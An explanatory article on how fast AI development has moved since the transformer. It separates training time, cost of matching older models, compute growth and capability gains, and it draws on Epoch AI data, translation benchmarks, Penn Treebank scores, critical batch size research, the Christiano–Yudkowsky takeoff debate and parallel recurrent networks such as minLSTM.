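# Scaling laws, compute trends and the speed of AI development after the transformer

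## The transformer and four meanings of development speed

The transformer is a neural network design that now underlies nearly all of the most capable language models. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced it for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), and trained their larger version in three and a half days on one machine with eight graphics chips. Less than six years later, OpenAI released GPT-4, also a transformer. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that training GPT-4 took almost three million times as many arithmetic operations as training the larger 2017 model.

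People often mean growth on that scale when they say that AI development sped up after the transformer. But they also use the phrase for how long a model takes to train, how cheaply a developer can match an older model, and how quickly models become more capable. These quantities have changed at different rates since 2017, and not all in the same direction, so it helps to distinguish them before asking what caused each change.

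### Training runs, loss and the two designs

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that set these strengths are called weights or parameters, and a large model has billions of them. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Our World in Data equates three English words with about four tokens.

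A training run is the continuous process that turns a network with useless weights into a finished model. Developers feed text through the network, compare its prediction at each position with the token that comes next, and adjust the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody has to label the text because it already contains the next token. Pre-training, the first and largest stage, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for a leading model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses.

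Loss measures how badly a model predicts. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, defines it at each position as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next word. Training lowers the average of this over the text. If the next word after the book's example, "Thanks for all the", is "fish" and the model gave it a probability of one half, the loss at that point is 0.69. If the probability was one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. Loss on real text never reaches zero, because even a perfect predictor could not know which of several sensible words a writer chose.

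Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are easily confused with FLOP per second, a measure of a chip's speed. A simple rule for transformers is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens in the training text, then by six. The six comes from a count in Epoch AI's *Estimation*. Each connection takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the network makes a prediction, and another four when the changes to the weights are calculated during training. A model with a billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

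Such figures are rough. For the larger of the two original transformers, Vaswani and colleagues reported 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, while Epoch AI counted the operations layer by layer and arrived at about 7 × 10^18, less than a third as much. An error of that size hardly matters for a quantity that has since grown by a factor of millions, but it matters a good deal when comparing two models from the same year.

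Before 2017 the leading language models were recurrent networks, especially LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). A recurrent network processes a text one word at a time. At each step it combines the current word with a hidden state, a list of numbers from the previous step, to compute a prediction and a new hidden state. In principle the hidden state can carry information from the beginning of the text. Because each step needs the previous hidden state, step 500 cannot start until step 499 has finished. Developers can process many separate texts in parallel, but not the steps within one text, and when texts are long, the chips' memory limits how many can be processed at once.

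For each position in a text, the transformer computes how relevant the other positions are and takes a weighted sum of what they contain, an operation called attention. When a transformer trains as a language model, a mask hides the later positions so that the model cannot copy the answer. Because the whole training text is available from the start, chips can do this work for all positions at once instead of one after another.

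### Four kinds of speed

"Development speed" can refer to any of these:

1. the training time of one frontier model, in days or months;
2. the time or the compute needed to reach a fixed performance;
3. the yearly growth of training compute;
4. the yearly gain in capability.

A frontier model is one that is among the most capable, or among the largest by training compute, when it is released. The two definitions usually overlap. In its work on training times, Epoch AI defines the frontier by size and counts a language model as frontier if it was among the five largest at its release.

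Development has become slower when measured by training time. According to the same analysis, training time for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 per year since 2020.

The cost of reaching a given level of performance, by contrast, has fallen sharply. Training GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, took 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU chips and cost about $43,000. Willison (2026) reproduces a note from the developer of nanochat, a small training project, who reached a higher score than GPT-2 on a combination of 22 tests in 3.04 hours, on eight Nvidia H100 chips, for about $73. The time fell 55-fold and the cost nearly 600-fold. Some of that fall is due to better chips and some to better methods and data, and measuring in hours or dollars does not separate the two. Measuring in FLOP removes the effect of better chips and leaves software progress, the fall over time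 in the training compute needed for a given capability. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that this requirement halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to the November 2026 figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. This rate measures how fast developers have scaled up an input, and in principle it could stay high for years while the resulting models barely improved.

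Capability is the output, and it is the hardest of the four to measure because it has no natural unit. One attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, but a 14-point gain does not make a model 14% better at anything in particular. The index is mainly useful for checking whether the pace has changed. Another attempt is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

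A hypothetical example shows how much these quantities can diverge. Suppose a laboratory trains a model in 30 days. Two years later, its cluster of chips is ten times as fast, and better methods have cut the compute needed for the old model's performance to a quarter. The laboratory could now match the old model in 18 hours (30 days divided by 40). But it wants a better model, so it puts 20 times the old training compute into a new run, which takes 60 days on the faster cluster. Training time has doubled, while the time to reach a fixed performance has fallen to a fortieth. Training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year. None of these numbers measures how much more capable the new model is, so the laboratory has to test it to find out.

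The question about the years after 2017 is which of the four quantities changed, and how much of each change can be explained by parallel hardware, spending, longer training runs, scaling laws, and better algorithms and data. An explanation that works for one quantity may fail for another. For example, better algorithms can explain why it became cheaper to reach an existing level of performance, but not why developers bought so many more chips.

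### What sets the length of a training run

One identity ties most of these causes together:

training time = training compute / (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

Peak speed is the number of operations per second a chip can perform under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a training run achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and Epoch AI puts typical utilisation at 30 to 50% for large runs spread over many chips.

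A cluster of 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, performs 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second at 40% utilisation. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take it 1.25 million seconds, or about 14.5 days. Epoch AI estimates from secondhand reports that training GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and took 95 days. If those estimates are right, OpenAI's cluster averaged about a third of the speed of the one in this example.

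Researchers often use the identity the other way round to estimate training compute, which developers seldom publish. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe multiplying training time, number of chips, peak speed and utilisation. OpenAI said, for instance, that its image model ImageGPT had trained for roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. With a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 30%, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The weak point is the assumed 30%, which is why Epoch AI prefers to count operations directly where a developer has published enough detail.

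The identity is true by definition, so it cannot explain anything on its own, but it shows which term a given cause affects. Faster chips raise the peak speed, and so do coarser number formats, because a chip processes low-precision numbers more quickly. Spending mostly raises the number of chips. The transformer's parallel design raises the number of chips that a single run can keep busy. With an LSTM, chips added beyond some point would mainly sit idle, which would lower utilisation. The terms are therefore not independent, and doubling the number of chips halves the training time only if utilisation doesn't fall.

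Better algorithms and data reduce the numerator, which is the training compute needed to reach a given performance. A developer can use the saving to shorten the run, or keep compute the same and train a better model. Training time, on the left-hand side, is partly a choice, since a developer willing to wait twice as long gets twice the training compute from the same chips. The identity does not include capability, so researchers need other evidence to relate capability to training compute.

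### Scaling laws and compute-equivalent gain

Some of that evidence comes from scaling laws. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to training compute, model size or the amount of data. Researchers train a series of models of increasing size by the same method, record the loss of each, fit a curve to the results, and extend it to models that nobody has trained yet. The curve typically falls smoothly and flattens, so each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. A scaling law affects the identity only indirectly, by giving developers a reason to raise training compute, since they can estimate what a larger run will achieve before they pay for it. Epoch AI holds that such consistent and predictable improvements led the laboratories to expand their training so aggressively. However, a predicted loss does not establish how well a model will perform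 useful tasks. The prediction also applies only to one family of models trained in one way, and a change of design or data can shift the curve or change its slope.

Compute-equivalent gain measures the size of such a change. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) defined it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* for improvements that developers add after the main training. To calculate it, one measures the improved model's performance, estimates how much training compute a model without the improvement would need to match it, and divides that figure by the improved model's training compute. An innovation that halves the compute needed for a given performance has a gain of 2. A run's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the gain of its methods over a fixed reference method, so a run of 10^24 FLOP with methods five times as efficient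 as the reference has an effective compute of 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Using a single multiplier assumes that the gain is the same for small and large runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead treat the gain as a function of training compute. The gain of a scale-dependent innovation grows with training compute, so a figure for it means little without the compute at which it holds. They also note that some advances do not affect this measure. FlashAttention, for example, computes attention with less traffic to and from a chip's memory, which shortens training without changing the number of operations. It therefore has a compute-equivalent gain of 1 and appears in the identity as higher utilisation.

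## What changed abruptly after 2017 and what did not

If the transformer made AI development speed up suddenly, at least one of the four quantities should jump or change its growth rate in 2017 or soon after. Training time is the easiest to check, because developers have often published it. One might expect it to have fallen, since the transformer lets chips process a whole text at once.

### Training times before and after the transformer

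Emberson (2024), in *The length of time spent training notable models is growing*, found that training runs have become about 1.2 times as long each year since 2010, which doubles their length in a little under four years. The figure covers notable models in Epoch AI's database, including vision, game, speech and biology systems as well as language models, but excludes fine-tuned versions of existing models.

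The Epoch AI data behind this trend list each model's training time in days and its training compute. Dividing the compute by the time gives the average speed of the hardware.

| Model | Published | Design | Days | Training compute (FLOP) | FLOP per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN LM | Sept 2010 | Recurrent | 21 | 5.4 × 10^16 | 2.6 × 10^15 |
| Seq2Seq LSTM | Sept 2014 | LSTM | 10 | 5.6 × 10^19 | 5.6 × 10^18 |
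| MoE-Multi | Jan 2017 | LSTM | 12 | 9.4 × 10^19 | 7.8 × 10^18 |
| Transformer | June 2017 | Transformer | 3.5 | 7.4 × 10^18 | 2.1 × 10^18 |
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | Transformer | 30 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 6.0 × 10^17 |
| BERT-Large | Oct 2018 | Transformer | 4 | 2.8 × 10^20 | 7.0 × 10^19 |
| T5-11B | Oct 2019 | Transformer | 20 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 1.7 × 10^21 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Transformer | 15 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^22 |
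| PaLM | April 2022 | Transformer | 64 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^22 |

MoE-Multi and the original transformer are both translation models, and they appeared five months apart. The transformer trained in 3.5 days, compared with 12 for MoE-Multi, because it used only about a thirteenth of the compute. Its chips together performed fewer operations per day than MoE-Multi's, so the shorter run is not evidence of a sudden gain in speed. Without the number of chips in each run, the comparison cannot show how much the transformer's parallel design helped.

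Training times changed less across the full list than in these examples. The median was 2.5 days for the 13 language-only models from before the transformer and 2.8 days for the 17 from the transformer to the end of 2019. Between the same two groups, median training compute rose more than 1,600-fold among models for which Epoch AI has an estimate, so nearly all of the growth came from more or faster hardware rather than longer training. That rise could have happened without a jump. The typical model in the later group came about five years after the typical model in the earlier one, and Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows by a factor of four to five a year, which compounds to about the same figure.

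Training times for language models rose sharply, but only later. The median for the 36 models from 2020 to 2022 was 24 days. The increase is mostly due to the largest models. The 21 that used more than 10^22 FLOP had a median of 33 days, while the 15 smaller ones had a median of about 7. Most of the smaller ones were also transformers, so the design alone cannot explain the long runs. The timing fits Epoch AI's conclusion that frontier training runs began to lengthen in 2020.

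The data show no break in training times at 2017, but a modest one could easily go undetected. The 13 early language models took anywhere from five hours to three weeks to train, a hundredfold range that a trend of 1.2-fold a year would need 25 years to cover. If the transformer had halved or doubled typical training times in 2017, the change would be hard to detect in 30 models with that much scatter. Adding the other domains makes the sample larger but harder to interpret, because a change in the mix of domains can move the average even if training times stay the same within each domain. Several vision models already trained for three or four weeks between 2014 and 2016, and OpenAI's game-playing system OpenAI Five trained for 296 days in 2019.

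### Yudkowsky and Christiano on key insights

Whether the transformer was an abrupt break from earlier progress matters to a wider dispute about how suddenly AI could transform the world. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. One of his reasons was that earlier AI applications had depended relatively little on key insights. If progress comes from many small improvements, a slightly worse system that already has large effects should exist shortly before any very powerful one.

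Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a much more abrupt transition, went through Christiano's essay in September 2021 and then debated it with him. Christiano had asked for historical examples of a single idea making the difference. Yudkowsky's suggestions in the transcript include the Wright brothers' aircraft, the Go program AlphaGo and the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2. In response to the remark about key insights, he asks, "Transformers as the key to text prediction?"

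His broader objection was that small technical changes can have large effects. He argued that AlphaGo added little to existing AI methods but still broke the trend in Go performance. One can always find something that changed continuously before a breakthrough, but it may not be what mattered.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to agree on a measure of progress. Christiano proposed tracking how quickly the compute needed for a given task falls, or holding resources fixed and tracking the quality of the results. Yudkowsky thought the first would be interesting but doubted it was relevant to anything important. He offered instead only a rough feeling that AI had moved faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020. If the transformer had simply accelerated progress, we would expect the opposite.

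Later that month Christiano set a more definite standard. He said it would surprise him if a clever innovation helped more than using four times as much compute, and that such gains should become rarer as a field grows. He then tested the transformer against this standard, using translation results from Vaswani and colleagues. He estimated that it reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 100 for English to German and about 10 for English to French. Both are well above four, and he accepted that they counted against his view, though he thought one case among many should not settle the question.

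However, this estimate depends heavily on which systems and scores one compares. A reader who reworked the same published results got anything from no reduction in compute to a more than 300-fold reduction. If the transformer did bring a jump in 2017, it was most likely in the compute needed for a given quality of translation, but these results vary too much to establish its size.

### The Penn Treebank scores

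Another reader answered Yudkowsky's question about transformers by pointing to the Penn Treebank, a language benchmark. The reader argued that scores had improved fairly smoothly since at least 2014 and kept improving at about the same rate in late 2017 and 2018, when the first transformer models were appearing.

The benchmark is small. According to NLP-progress' *Language modeling*, it has 929,000 words for training and 82,000 for testing, with a vocabulary of the 10,000 most frequent words. Researchers report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 50 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words.

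The scores below for the years up to 2016 come from the compilation *Perplexity (lower is better) of Neural Language Models* (2018), and the later ones come from OpenCodePapers, an archive of benchmark results. They do not include every record.

| Date | Model | Perplexity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Recurrent network combined with older methods | 98.3 | 4.59 |
| 2014 | LSTM | 78.4 | 4.36 |
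| 2016 | LSTM | 75.0 | 4.32 |
| 2017–18 | LSTMs with dynamic evaluation | 46.3–46.5 | 3.84 |
| Feb 2019 | GPT-2 (transformer) | 35.8 | 3.58 |
| Sept 2019 | Mogrifier LSTM with dynamic evaluation | 44.9 | 3.80 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 (transformer) | 20.5 | 3.02 |

The transformer caused no jump in these scores in 2017 or 2018, but the leading models of those years were still LSTMs, so their smooth progress is not evidence of what the transformer could do. The scores were also measured under different rules. Dynamic evaluation lets a model keep adapting to the test text as it reads, which lowers perplexity, and the compilation with the earlier scores excludes methods that use test data in such ways. Some of the improvement between 2016 and 2018 may therefore reflect a change in the test conditions.

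Scores improved quickly once transformers took the lead in 2019. Loss had fallen by about 0.75 between 2012 and 2018, and it fell by another 0.8 or so in the next two years. The transformer design was not the only reason. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained on far more text than the benchmark supplies. They were also much bigger, with about 1.5 billion and 175 billion parameters respectively, compared with 22 to 26 million for the LSTMs at the top of the list.

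LSTMs and transformers rank differently when they are trained on the same text. *Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing* (2020) compared them on two small collections, the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. The LSTMs consistently had better perplexity, although the transformers did better on a measure of how well predictions match human guesses. A benchmark with under a million words of training text is therefore a poor test of the transformer's advantage.

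On the One Billion Word benchmark, which has almost a thousand times as much training text, the transformer's main contribution was to come close to the old result with about a ninetieth of the parameters. The OpenCodePapers list for the benchmark gives a perplexity of 23.7 in 2016 for an ensemble that combined LSTMs with another type of model and had 43 billion parameters. In 2018 a single transformer with 0.46 billion parameters reached 23.9. The true gain in efficiency was probably smaller, because an ensemble is an inefficient way to gain a little accuracy and parameters are not the same as compute. A larger transformer beat the ensemble only slightly, so the change is hardly visible on a graph of the best score by year, which can largely miss an improvement in efficiency.

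### What a smooth benchmark can miss

Critics in the same debate raised a deeper objection to using perplexity after someone placed GPT-3 on the Penn Treebank trend and found it only a year or two ahead of schedule. GPT-3 attracted attention because it could do new things, such as picking up a task from a few examples in its input. No one could have predicted this ability from a perplexity of 20.5. When the critics asked for a forecast from 2018 connecting particular abilities with particular scores, the defenders of the trend could not offer one.

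An ability can improve smoothly with model size and still look like a sudden jump to users. Suppose models get gradually better at arithmetic as they grow, going from almost useless to fairly good over a tenfold increase in size. GPT-3 has more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and OpenAI published it 15 months later. To someone who tries only those two flagship models, the skill seems to arrive all at once.

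Defenders of perplexity as a measure of progress reasonably answered that it does track some things people care about. Google researchers found a nearly linear relation between a chatbot's perplexity and human ratings of how sensible and specific its answers were. The defenders were also suspicious that the quantity said to have jumped was so often one that nobody had measured. This is a fair complaint about vague impressions of progress, but it does not apply to arithmetic, which is easy to test. The fairest reading is probably that prediction improved without a visible break in 2017, while some practical abilities arrived quickly in 2019 and 2020.

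The early data are also thin. The online leaderboard used in the debate goes back only to about 2013, as the reader who brought up the Penn Treebank acknowledged. That reader pointed to gradual progress before then and thought it did not look radically slower. But a few years of scores on a small benchmark, from groups that followed different rules, can't establish the earlier rate of progress reliably enough to show whether it changed in 2017.

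### One large step or several

The argument resumed on different grounds in 2025, when Ruthenis (2025) predicted in *A Bear Case* that large language models would not lead to general intelligence and that a different approach would eventually replace them, probably in the 2030s. In the discussion that followed, he argued that technology advances by discrete inventions rather than by small adjustments to whatever currently works best. He gave the example of the move from fully connected neural networks, in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next, to transformers, which he said "definitely wasn't continuous".

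Others replied that he had skipped the stages in between. Recurrent networks led to LSTMs, and researchers separately developed skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it to later layers. Researchers added attention to recurrent networks for machine translation about three years before the transformer, and self-attention, in which a text attends to itself, also came before 2017. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence and relied on attention alone. That change itself involved several ideas, including using multiple attention operations side by side and scaling their scores in a particular way. On this account, at most the move from the LSTM to the transformer was a single step, and earlier work had partly prepared it.

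Much of the disagreement between Ruthenis and his critics arises because he was talking about designs and they were mostly talking about performance. He said that how smoothly performance improves was a different question. His critics pointed out that a graph of perplexity over time has no visible jump when transformers arrive, only a possible change of slope, which might itself come from a change in how people measured. Removing recurrence can be a sharp change in design without causing a jump in perplexity.

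### How a better design can leave the trend smooth

The size of the gain is part of the explanation. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and a new design cuts the compute needed for any given performance to a fifth. If every developer adopts it overnight, effective compute jumps fivefold, which equals only about 13 months of ordinary growth. If adoption takes three years instead, effective compute grows about 7.7-fold a year until adoption is complete, then returns to 4.5-fold. On a logarithmic graph, the line becomes about a third steeper for those three years, a change that would be easy to miss with only a few noisy scores a year.

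Researchers adopted the transformer gradually. It appeared in June 2017, but no transformer had the best result on the Penn Treebank until February 2019, and researchers were still publishing better LSTMs that September. Compute also kept growing, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes more of the improvement in performance between 2012 and 2023 to that growth than to better algorithms, even though the period includes the transformer. When compute contributes that much every year, a single invention has to improve performance by a very large amount to stand out.

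New designs also tend to start out worse than they later become. A prototype enters a list of best results only after researchers have improved it enough to slightly outperform the established method, so its first appearance is a small improvement. Ruthenis himself suggested this as a reason why performance can look continuous when one technology replaces another. The larger gains come later, as people refine the design and give it more compute. If its advantage grows with scale, the trend bends over several years rather than breaking on a single date.

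A smooth trend is weak evidence that an invention was unimportant. Without the transformer, progress might have slowed as LSTMs reached their limits, in which case the invention sustained the existing rate of progress rather than increasing it. Some participants in the 2021 debate were sure that language models would have stalled without it. Christiano replied that this depends on what other researchers would have done, given that attention was already popular in combination with LSTMs. Historical scores cannot settle the question, because they record only what happened with the transformer available.

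For the four meanings of development speed, the evidence around 2017 comes to this:

| Meaning | Evidence around 2017 | Jump, gradual change or too little data? |
|---|---|---|
| Training time of one frontier model | Notable runs lengthen about 1.2-fold a year from 2010; language-only runs lengthen mainly after 2019 | Gradual change |
| Time or compute to reach a fixed performance | Estimates for translation range from no saving to more than 300-fold | Too little data, though a jump is plausible |
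| Yearly growth of training compute | Four to five times a year for notable models, with faster growth for language models | Gradual change |
| Yearly gain in capability | No jump in Penn Treebank scores in 2017–18; rapid improvement in 2019–20 with much larger models and more text | Gradual change in text prediction; too little data on wider abilities |

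## Why transformers make better use of parallel chips

A modern chip reaches its peak speed only when it has thousands of calculations to do at once. A transformer processing a text provides far more simultaneous calculations than an LSTM does, so it trains faster. This is the usual explanation for why transformers displaced LSTMs, but results from newer recurrent networks that also train in parallel suggest that the explanation is incomplete.

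### How each design processes 1,000 tokens

Suppose a training text is 1,000 tokens long. Besides its hidden state, an LSTM layer carries a second list of numbers from token to token, the cell state, which acts as its memory. From each token and the previous hidden state it computes three gates, which are lists of numbers between 0 and 1, and a candidate for new memory content. Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, give the update that follows:

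new cell state = forget gate × old cell state + input gate × candidate

The output gate controls how much of the new cell state appears in the new hidden state. For this text, the layer goes through 1,000 rounds, one after another. Training then takes another 1,000 rounds in the opposite direction to work out how each weight affected the loss.

Each round also uses the hardware inefficiently. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a graphics chip divides a matrix multiplication among its many processors. Each processor needs the others' results for the next round, so the chip writes them to its main memory and reads them back, once for every token.

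A transformer layer starts with all 1,000 tokens in one table, with a row of numbers for each. Three matrix multiplications turn every row into a query, a key and a value. Multiplying the queries by the keys gives a table of 1,000 by 1,000 scores, one for each pair of positions. The layer masks the scores for later positions, converts each row of scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. A small network then processes each position separately with the same parameters, so this step also consists mostly of large matrix multiplications. The layer can process all the positions in parallel because it doesn't need its output for one token to compute its output for the next.

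The transformer's layers still have to run one after another, but their number does not depend on the length of the text. The advantage applies only to training, because a trained transformer generates text one token at a time, with each new token depending on the one before.

Vaswani and colleagues compared recurrent and attention layers using the number of tokens, *n*, and the number of values that represent each token, *d*. Ignoring constant factors, a recurrent layer takes n·d² operations in n sequential steps. An attention layer takes n²·d operations in a fixed number of sequential steps, regardless of the text's length. Attention therefore needs less arithmetic when n is smaller than d, which is usual for single sentences. With d = 512, a 50-token text takes 1.3 million operations with attention and 13 million with recurrence. A 1,000-token text takes 512 million with attention and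 262 million with recurrence, but attention can still finish much sooner because the recurrent layer needs 1,000 steps in a row.

These formulas do not show that a whole transformer needs fewer operations than an LSTM, because they leave out the small network after attention and the multiplications that produce the queries, keys and values. Those operations also grow as n·d², and *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) notes that such layers do the great majority of a transformer's arithmetic.

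### Fewer operations or fewer days

The original evidence came from translation. Google's LSTM system, GNMT, appeared in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). ConvS2S, from *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017), is a convolutional network, which computes each position from a small window of neighbouring positions. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human ones, on a scale up to 100. The results for English to French were:

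| System | Design | Hardware | Days | Estimated cost (FLOP) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | LSTM | 96 K80 chips | 6, plus about 3 of refinement | 1.4 × 10^20 | 39.92 |
| ConvS2S | Convolutional | 8 M40 chips | 37 | 1.5 × 10^20 | 40.46 |
| Transformer, larger version | Attention | 8 P100 chips | 3.5 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 41.8 |

*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) describes another rival, which placed thousands of specialised subnetworks between LSTM layers and used only a few of them for each input. It scored 40.56, and training it took 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Vaswani and colleagues give the transformer's score as 41.8 in their abstract and results table but 41.0 in the text. Both figures are higher than the score of any rival single model, but 41.0 is slightly below the best ensemble's 41.29.

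For English to German, the smaller transformer trained for 12 hours on the same eight chips and scored 27.3. That beat every earlier system, including ensembles, with an estimated third of the training compute of ConvS2S and a seventh of GNMT's. The larger transformer scored 28.4, but its estimated training compute matched that of a single GNMT model. On French, the smaller transformer scored 38.1, below all three rival systems.

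Vaswani and colleagues estimated the number of operations used to train each system from the training time and an assumed speed for each type of chip. A system that left its chips idle half the time would therefore appear to use twice as many operations as it did. The estimate for GNMT matches six days on 96 chips, so it leaves out the refinement that raised GNMT's score to 39.92.

Compared with GNMT, the transformer cut the estimated training computation to a sixth, but training time fell only from six days to 3.5, or from about nine days including refinement. Google had made up for GNMT's greater computation by using 12 times as many chips. Recurrence prevented parallel work within a sentence, but Google could still process many sentences at once by running 12 copies of the model on separate machines, each updating a shared set of weights.

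ConvS2S used the same number of chips as the transformer but took more than ten times as long to train. The transformer's chips were about 1.6 times faster, which leaves a factor of nearly 7 unexplained. Recurrence cannot explain the rest, because ConvS2S is a convolutional network and also processes all positions at once. The transformer may have needed fewer operations, kept its chips busier or learned more from each example, but the compute estimates cannot distinguish between these explanations.

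Vaswani and colleagues gave a reason why the transformer might learn more easily. In a recurrent layer, information from the first token has to pass through every later step to reach the last. In an attention layer, any two positions connect directly, which should make it easier to learn relations between distant words. This would help even on a single slow chip. The 2017 results are therefore good evidence that the transformer took less compute to train, but weak evidence that parallelism was the main reason.

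### How far more chips can shorten a run

Developers usually spread training over many chips by giving each chip part of a batch, the set of texts that the model processes before its weights are adjusted. Each chip computes a gradient, the direction to change the weights to reduce the loss on its share. The chips combine their gradients, adjust the weights and begin the next step. With more chips, a developer can process the same batch faster or a larger batch in the same time. Larger batches can shorten the run by reducing the number of steps, or let the developer train on more text in the same time.

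Training steps have to happen in order, because each one starts from the weights the last one produced. Larger batches therefore help only if they make each step more useful. The gradient from a small batch is mostly noise, so averaging over more text improves it. Once two batches of the same size would give nearly the same gradient, making them larger helps little.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, put this trade-off into a formula:

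(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

S is the number of steps needed to reach a given performance, and E is the amount of data processed in those steps. S_min is the fewest steps possible, using very large batches, and E_min is the least data possible, using very small ones. The critical batch size is E_min divided by S_min. A run at that batch size takes twice the minimum steps and twice the minimum data.

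Suppose a model needs at least 10,000 steps and at least 10 billion tokens, so its critical batch size is one million tokens.

| Batch size (tokens) | Steps | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 110,000 | 11 billion |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 20 billion |
| 10 million | 11,000 | 110 billion |

If the developer adds chips in proportion to the batch size, each step takes about the same time. The first tenfold increase in chips then makes the run 5.5 times as fast and less than doubles the training compute. The next tenfold increase shortens the run by only another 45% and multiplies the compute by 5.5.

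McCandlish and colleagues estimated the critical batch size from the noise in the gradients. Their estimate had the right order of magnitude on eight tasks, including image recognition, language modelling and the video game Dota 2. They also found that the critical size grows as the loss falls, and that model size affects it mainly by changing the loss.

More recent work on language models mostly agrees. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a law that other researchers fitted in 2024, which puts the critical batch at 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens for a run on D tokens. That is about 3.4 million tokens for a run on 100 billion. With ten times as much data, the critical batch is only about three times as large, so a run at the critical batch size needs more than three times as many steps. Adding chips to enlarge the batch therefore can't keep training time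 constant as the data grows, unless each step also becomes faster. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) likewise finds that the relation between batch size and steps depends on the amount of data but hardly on model size.

The critical batch size also changes during a training run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured it directly while training models with one billion and seven billion parameters. In both, it began near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off, following much the same pattern. Increasing the batch size during training let the smaller model reach a slightly lower loss than in its original run while taking 43% fewer steps.

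The limit is not sharp, however. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports runs on 10.4 billion tokens, for which the 2024 law gives a critical batch size of about 1.2 million tokens. Batches of two million tokens changed the best loss by no more than 0.004. The threshold may depend on the training method and on how much extra loss a researcher will tolerate.

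Communication between chips sets another limit. When chips split a batch of text, each has to receive about two numbers for every parameter in the model at every step, however small its share of the text. Adding chips reduces the arithmetic that each one does but not this traffic, which eventually takes longer than the arithmetic. Chips can also split matrices or hold different layers or specialised subnetworks, but all of these require communication too.

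Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled these overheads for a three-month training run. With 2024 technology, utilisation begins to fall above about 10^28 FLOP, which was then a hundred times the largest run and about three years of growth away. Specialised high-bandwidth links between machines could raise that threshold to about 10^30 FLOP. In their model, runs above roughly 10^31 FLOP are impossible even at low utilisation, because small delays add up across all the training steps and layers that must be processed in order. Going much beyond that limit would require larger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers. The calculation is theoretical and leaves out some data traffic, so real runs may reach these limits at smaller sizes.

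Training a transformer requires computing its layers in order and its training steps in order, and adding chips cannot remove either constraint. An LSTM has a third constraint, because it must also process the tokens in each sequence in order.

### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

If this third chain was all that held LSTMs back, removing it should make them competitive. Some recurrent networks can avoid it. Consider a recurrence of this form, in which v is the network's memory:

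v(t) = a(t) × v(t−1) + b(t)

If all the values of a and b are known beforehand, a chip can merge two consecutive updates into one update of the same form. It can merge all the neighbouring pairs at once, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. This method, called a parallel scan, covers 1,000 tokens in about 10 rounds. State space models such as Mamba use recurrences of this kind.

The LSTM's cell state follows the same formula, but its gates depend on the previous hidden state, so a and b are not known beforehand. Feng and colleagues removed that dependence, along with the output gate and some limits on the size of the numbers, and called the result minLSTM. A training step was 235 times as fast as an ordinary LSTM's on 512-token texts and 1,361 times as fast on 4,096-token texts. They wrote both networks in plain code rather than using the optimised LSTM that developers normally use,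 so the practical gain would be smaller. minLSTM also needed about 88% more memory to train.

When trained to predict the works of Shakespeare one character at a time, the simpler network, minLSTM, still reached a loss of 1.555, close to a transformer's 1.547. But this dataset is tiny, and Feng and colleagues had only older chips with 16 gigabytes of memory, which ruled out large experiments.

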